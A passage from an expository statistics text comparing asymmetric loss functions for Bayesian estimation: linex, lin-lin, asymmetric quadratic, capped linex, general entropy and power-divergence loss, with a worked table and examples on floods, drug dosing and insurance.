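The strongest reason to doubt the exponential form is its behaviour far from zero. The figures in *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* show that raising *a* from 0.8 to 1 more than doubles the loss from an overestimate of 4 and multiplies the loss from an overestimate of 8 by five. Uncertainty about *a* therefore hardly matters for ordinary errors but makes the loss from extreme ones very uncertain.

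This example shows the effect on an estimate when a = 1. The posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for a 1 per cent chance that the true value is 8 lower. The other losses in the table have the same ratio as linex between the losses for errors of +1 and −1, and the capped version never exceeds 10.

| Loss | Best estimate, normal posterior | With the 1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
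| Linex | −0.50 | −3.93 |
| Asymmetric quadratic | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| Lin-lin | −0.42 | −0.43 |
| Linex capped at 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 |

With linex, the 1 per cent chance pulls the estimate below almost every value that is likely in the other 99 per cent of cases. This would be right if an overestimate of 8 did about 4,000 times the harm of an overestimate of 1. But the analyst obtained *a* from a question about errors of 1, and the ratio of 4,000 follows from the exponential form of the loss. Before accepting such an estimate, the analyst should ask how much harm an error of 8 would do.

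### What other losses keep and give up

Lin-lin loss keeps the ratio of the penalties for overestimation and underestimation the same for errors of every size, so the decision maker has to specify only that ratio. A few extreme values barely move the estimate, but the estimate also does not reflect how far the tail extends. If the worst 5 per cent of outcomes became ten times as bad, an estimate at the 33rd percentile would not change. Lin-lin also has a corner at zero, whereas linex is smooth and therefore easier to minimize when there are many unknowns.

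Asymmetric quadratic loss also keeps the ratio constant but gives large errors more weight. The best estimate is where r times the average overshoot equals the average shortfall, counting each as zero when it does not occur. Gu and colleagues put lin-lin and asymmetric quadratic loss in one family. They recommend the linear form when outliers should have less influence and the quadratic form when large errors deserve a heavier penalty, for example in finance or security. The quadratic penalty also accelerates on the side with the lighter penalty. Linex would better describe this side for an assessor who loses tax in direct proportion to an undervaluation.

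Wang and colleagues cap linex loss at a fixed threshold because the uncapped version performs poorly when the data contain outliers. The cap keeps the expected loss finite, even with a Student t posterior, but the capped curve is no longer convex, so a search can stop at a point that is not the best one. To deal with this, their algorithm solves a series of simpler problems in which each point beyond the threshold gets a weight of practically zero. That is sensible if the extreme points are recording mistakes, but if they are real floods, the cap treats a disaster as no worse than an error that just reaches the threshold. The choice of threshold therefore needs as much justification as the choice of *a*.

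All these losses depend on the difference between estimate and truth. *Ratio-based Loss Functions* (Helgerth and Christmann, 2026) proves that no such loss, except one that is always zero, can stay the same when the estimate and the truth are both multiplied by a constant. The paper gives the example of a drug dose based on body weight. An error of 2 kilograms may be irrelevant for an adult of 80 kilograms, but measuring a child of 8 kilograms as 10 makes the dose 25 per cent too high. General entropy loss, which is linex loss applied to the logarithms of the estimate and the truth, handles such cases.

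Power-divergence loss is another option for positive quantities. Pearse, Cressie and Gunawan (2024), in *Optimal prediction of positive-valued spatial processes*, define it for an estimate d and a parameter λ as

(θ((θ/d)^λ − 1) + λ(d − θ)) / (λ(λ + 1)),

with limiting forms at λ = 0 and λ = −1. The best estimate is (E[θ^(λ+1)])^(1/(λ+1)), which is the mean at λ = 0 and rises with λ. General entropy loss with a = −(λ + 1) has the same best estimate. The two losses differ in how they compare errors across cases. A 20 per cent error costs the same under entropy loss whatever the true value, while under power-divergence loss it costs twice as much when the true value is twice as large. The latter suits an insurer whose bill grows with the value of the property.

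Pearse and colleagues measure asymmetry by comparing an estimate that is too low by some factor with one that is too high by the same factor. By this standard, squared error loss is not symmetric, because the loss from reporting double the true value is four times the loss from reporting half of it. Power-divergence loss is symmetric at λ = 1, where it simplifies to (θ − d)²/(2d). If the true value is 10, estimates of 5 and 20 both give a loss of 2.5. At λ = 3, the loss from halving is 2.6 times the loss from doubling.

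The best estimate under power-divergence loss requires only that the average of θ^(λ+1) be finite, a much weaker condition than linex needs. If the logarithm of a river's crest height θ is normal, the average of exp(|a|θ) is infinite, so linex with a negative *a* gives no usable forecast, however close *a* is to zero. If the median is 4 metres and the standard deviation is 0.5 on the log scale, the power-divergence forecast is 5.1 metres at λ = 1 and 6.6 metres at λ = 3, compared with a mean of 4.5. The forecaster still has to choose λ, and can again do so by judging how much worse it is to forecast half the true height than double it.
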